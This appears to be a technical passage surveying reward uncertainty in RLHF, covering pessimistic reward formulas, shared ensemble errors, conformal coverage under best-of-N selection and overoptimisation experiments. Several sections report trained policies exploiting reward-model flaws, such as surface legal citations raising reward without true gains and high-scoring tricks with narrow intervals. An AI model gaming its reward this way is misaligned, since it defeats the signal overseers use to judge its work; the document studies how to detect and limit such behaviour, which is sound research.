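Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace an uncertain reward r when training has a penalty of τ·KL. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of r with a worse one, but must pay τ times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice makes each value of r more likely in proportion to exp(−r/τ), and the resulting reward is

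−τ·log E[exp(−r/τ)].

If r is normal with mean μ and variance s², this formula equals μ − s²/(2τ). For an ensemble, the formula approaches the mean score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks, so it links the main ensemble rules.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version by treating exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over r. The result, τ·log E[exp(r/τ)], has the opposite signs from the adversarial version and raises the reward when uncertainty is greater. Only the assumption of an adversary justifies pessimism, since a Bayesian who simply maximises expected reward would use the unadjusted mean.

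The normal formula can be badly wrong when the ensemble splits. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 4 and two score it 0. The mean is then 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| τ | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −3.20 |

At τ = 1 the normal formula is too lenient, and at τ = 0.2 it gives a reward far below the lowest score in the ensemble. If the lower tail of the reward distribution is as heavy as that of Student's t distribution, the expectation in the exact formula is infinite and every response gets a reward of minus infinity.

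Even when uncertainty is normal, an unknown reward scale can change which response the formula favors. Let τ = 1, and suppose response A has mean 1 and variance 0.5, while response B has a known reward of 0.8. The formula gives A a score of 0.75, so B wins. If we halve all rewards, A has mean 0.5 and variance 0.125, so it scores 0.44 against 0.40 for B and wins. The sign loss doesn't determine the reward's scale, so it can't determine which choice is right. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation avoids this reversal because halving the rewards halves both the mean and the penalty.

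Small ensembles give noisy variance estimates. With five members, the relative error is about 71%, as Hahami and colleagues note. If scores are normally distributed, one response in twenty gets less than 18% of the penalty it should, and a policy that searches widely will tend to favour those responses.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why agreement can be misleading. Suppose J models have errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average of their scores then has error variance 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J, while the expected disagreement among them is (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For four models:

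| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

As the models share more of their errors, their average becomes less accurate but they disagree less, so the penalty shrinks when it should grow. Analyzing the scores alone can't fix this, because the scores would be the same if every model's error were higher by some amount and the response's true quality were lower by that amount.

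The bias of cross-entropy in the earlier two-group example is a shared error of this kind. As the data grows, the models converge on the wrong direction. Training with the sign loss removes this bias, but the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble is then not a valid measure of uncertainty.

Shared errors can also be biased in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a language model is to reach the right answer. These models consistently overestimated success before calibration, and calibration brought their average error close to zero. But even if the average error is zero over all responses, it may not be zero over the ones a policy picks.

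### One hundred candidates

Suppose a developer scores 100 candidate responses and computes a lower bound for each. Each bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, so the true reward falls below it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 100 true rewards falls below its bound is 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

The developer then picks the response with the highest lower bound. The chance that this response is overrated depends on how much the candidates' true rewards differ. The table assumes normal errors with standard deviation 1 and normally distributed true rewards.

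| Standard deviation of true rewards | Chance that the chosen response is overrated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 19% |

Subtracting 3.28 standard errors instead of 1.645 would make all 100 bounds hold at once with 95% probability. But every bound would move by the same amount, so the developer would still pick the same response. Valid coverage may therefore not help the developer choose among candidates. It is still essential for claiming that the chosen response beats a reference response, because the wider margin guards against the winner's curse.

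Errors are more dangerous when the intervals around them are narrow. Suppose 1% of responses use a trick that gives them a very high score and a narrow interval, and the intervals for all other responses contain the true reward. Coverage is then 99%, which is above 95%. Yet the highest-scoring of 100 responses uses the trick 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 almost always does.

Conformal guarantees can account for a difference between the calibration and test distributions, but they then guarantee less coverage. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. We can calculate this distance for best-of-N sampling.

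| N | Distance from a single random response | Guaranteed coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 0.5% |

In the *C-GRPO* experiments, coverage stayed well above the bound even when the test questions came from a very different subject. But those questions were not selected for their high scores.

Reweighting the calibration responses to resemble the policy's choices can restore coverage. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the necessary probabilities are usually intractable for whole sequences, except with models that generate one token at a time. Even with exact weights, 10,000 calibration responses carry only about as much information for best-of-100 as 199 equally weighted ones, because much of the data gets very little weight. A developer might do better to collect new labels for responses that the policy chooses.

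### What happens during training

Recent experiments still find overoptimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with rewards based on written marking criteria. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward favoured surface features of legal writing, such as citations, and rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A reward designed in advance like this has no sampling error, so a confidence interval for sampling error would not reveal the problem.

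The amount of preference data limits what any method can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is now the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the data limit by only 37%. The proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, which a reward model with good features would contradict. Still, in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, the highest true reward reached by best-of-N followed the predicted √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992, although log M fitted almost as well at 0.990).

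One proposal is to set a KL budget proportional to log(pM). This budget needs no uncertainty estimate for individual responses, so any penalty based on uncertainty should outperform it. But p is unknown, so in practice the developer must tune the budget too.

Ensembles reduce overrating but do not eliminate it. Afrin and Shihab cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that already found this. In their own test, five reward models judged 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The ensemble chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and it overrated its chosen answers less. About 44 problems had at least one correct candidate. Penalising disagreement between the models led to a correct choice on 13 of these, and plain averaging on 12. The language model producing the answers was weak, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

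The most relevant training experiment is in *Range-GRPO* by Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026). They trained a small language model to choose the best of several candidates. The true reward was known, and the intervals were designed to cover it 90% of the time. They reweighted the calibration data as the policy changed. The table shows how often the trained policy chose the best candidate, averaged over three runs.

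| Reward signal | Accuracy | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 30.3% | 93.3% |
| Midpoint | 31.8% | 93.0% |
| Upper end | 29.8% | 93.4% |
| Weights of Pan and colleagues | 20.4% | 94.4% |
| Pairwise weights | 39.4% | 93.1% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which compares responses in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide intervals. It leads the midpoint by less than one standard error and the weights of Pan and colleagues by almost four. Accuracy varied widely even though coverage was valid in every row, so valid coverage alone doesn't produce a good policy. Pessimism didn't visibly help either, since the lower end did no better than the upper end. Because every method used calibrated intervals, the experiment can't show whether calibration made a difference. Coverage is also an average over all unlabelled responses in training, not just those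 the policy came to favour.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare calibrated and uncalibrated penalties of the same average size, with a known true reward. The simplest version uses simulated people whose average weights are known and a linear reward with a handful of features, so that valid regions for the sign loss are available. For each new dataset, the researcher would train policies with

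- a KL budget and no other penalty
- a penalty from the standard bootstrap, which has invalid coverage
- a penalty from the modified bootstrap of Cattaneo and colleagues, which has valid coverage
- the modified bootstrap's penalties shuffled among responses.

The reward needs several free weights. With only one, both bootstraps give each response a standard error proportional to the same feature, so equalising the average penalties makes the two sets of penalties identical. Stretching an ensemble's intervals until they reach 95% coverage would also fail as a comparison, because equalising the average penalties would undo the stretching. Shuffling the penalties among responses tests whether it matters which responses get the large ones.

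The researcher would compare the policies' true rewards at the same KL divergence and count how often each policy is worse than the reference. If the two bootstraps do equally well and both do better than the shuffled penalties, a rough warning signal is enough for training. If policies with the valid penalty fall below the reference less often, coverage is worth the extra work. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 15% one takes about 140 complete repetitions per method, each with new comparisons and a new reward model. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies per method, but in their ensemble experiment all of them used the same ten reward models, so the results don't show how often a new dataset would lead to a bad policy.

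A second version could use a large reward model as the truth and language models as policies, as Aouad and colleagues do. No valid region is available with thousands of features, so the researcher would calibrate one set of intervals on the reference policy's responses and another on the current policy's responses. Measuring coverage separately for the responses each policy chooses would show whether training had led the policy to responses where the intervals are wrong.
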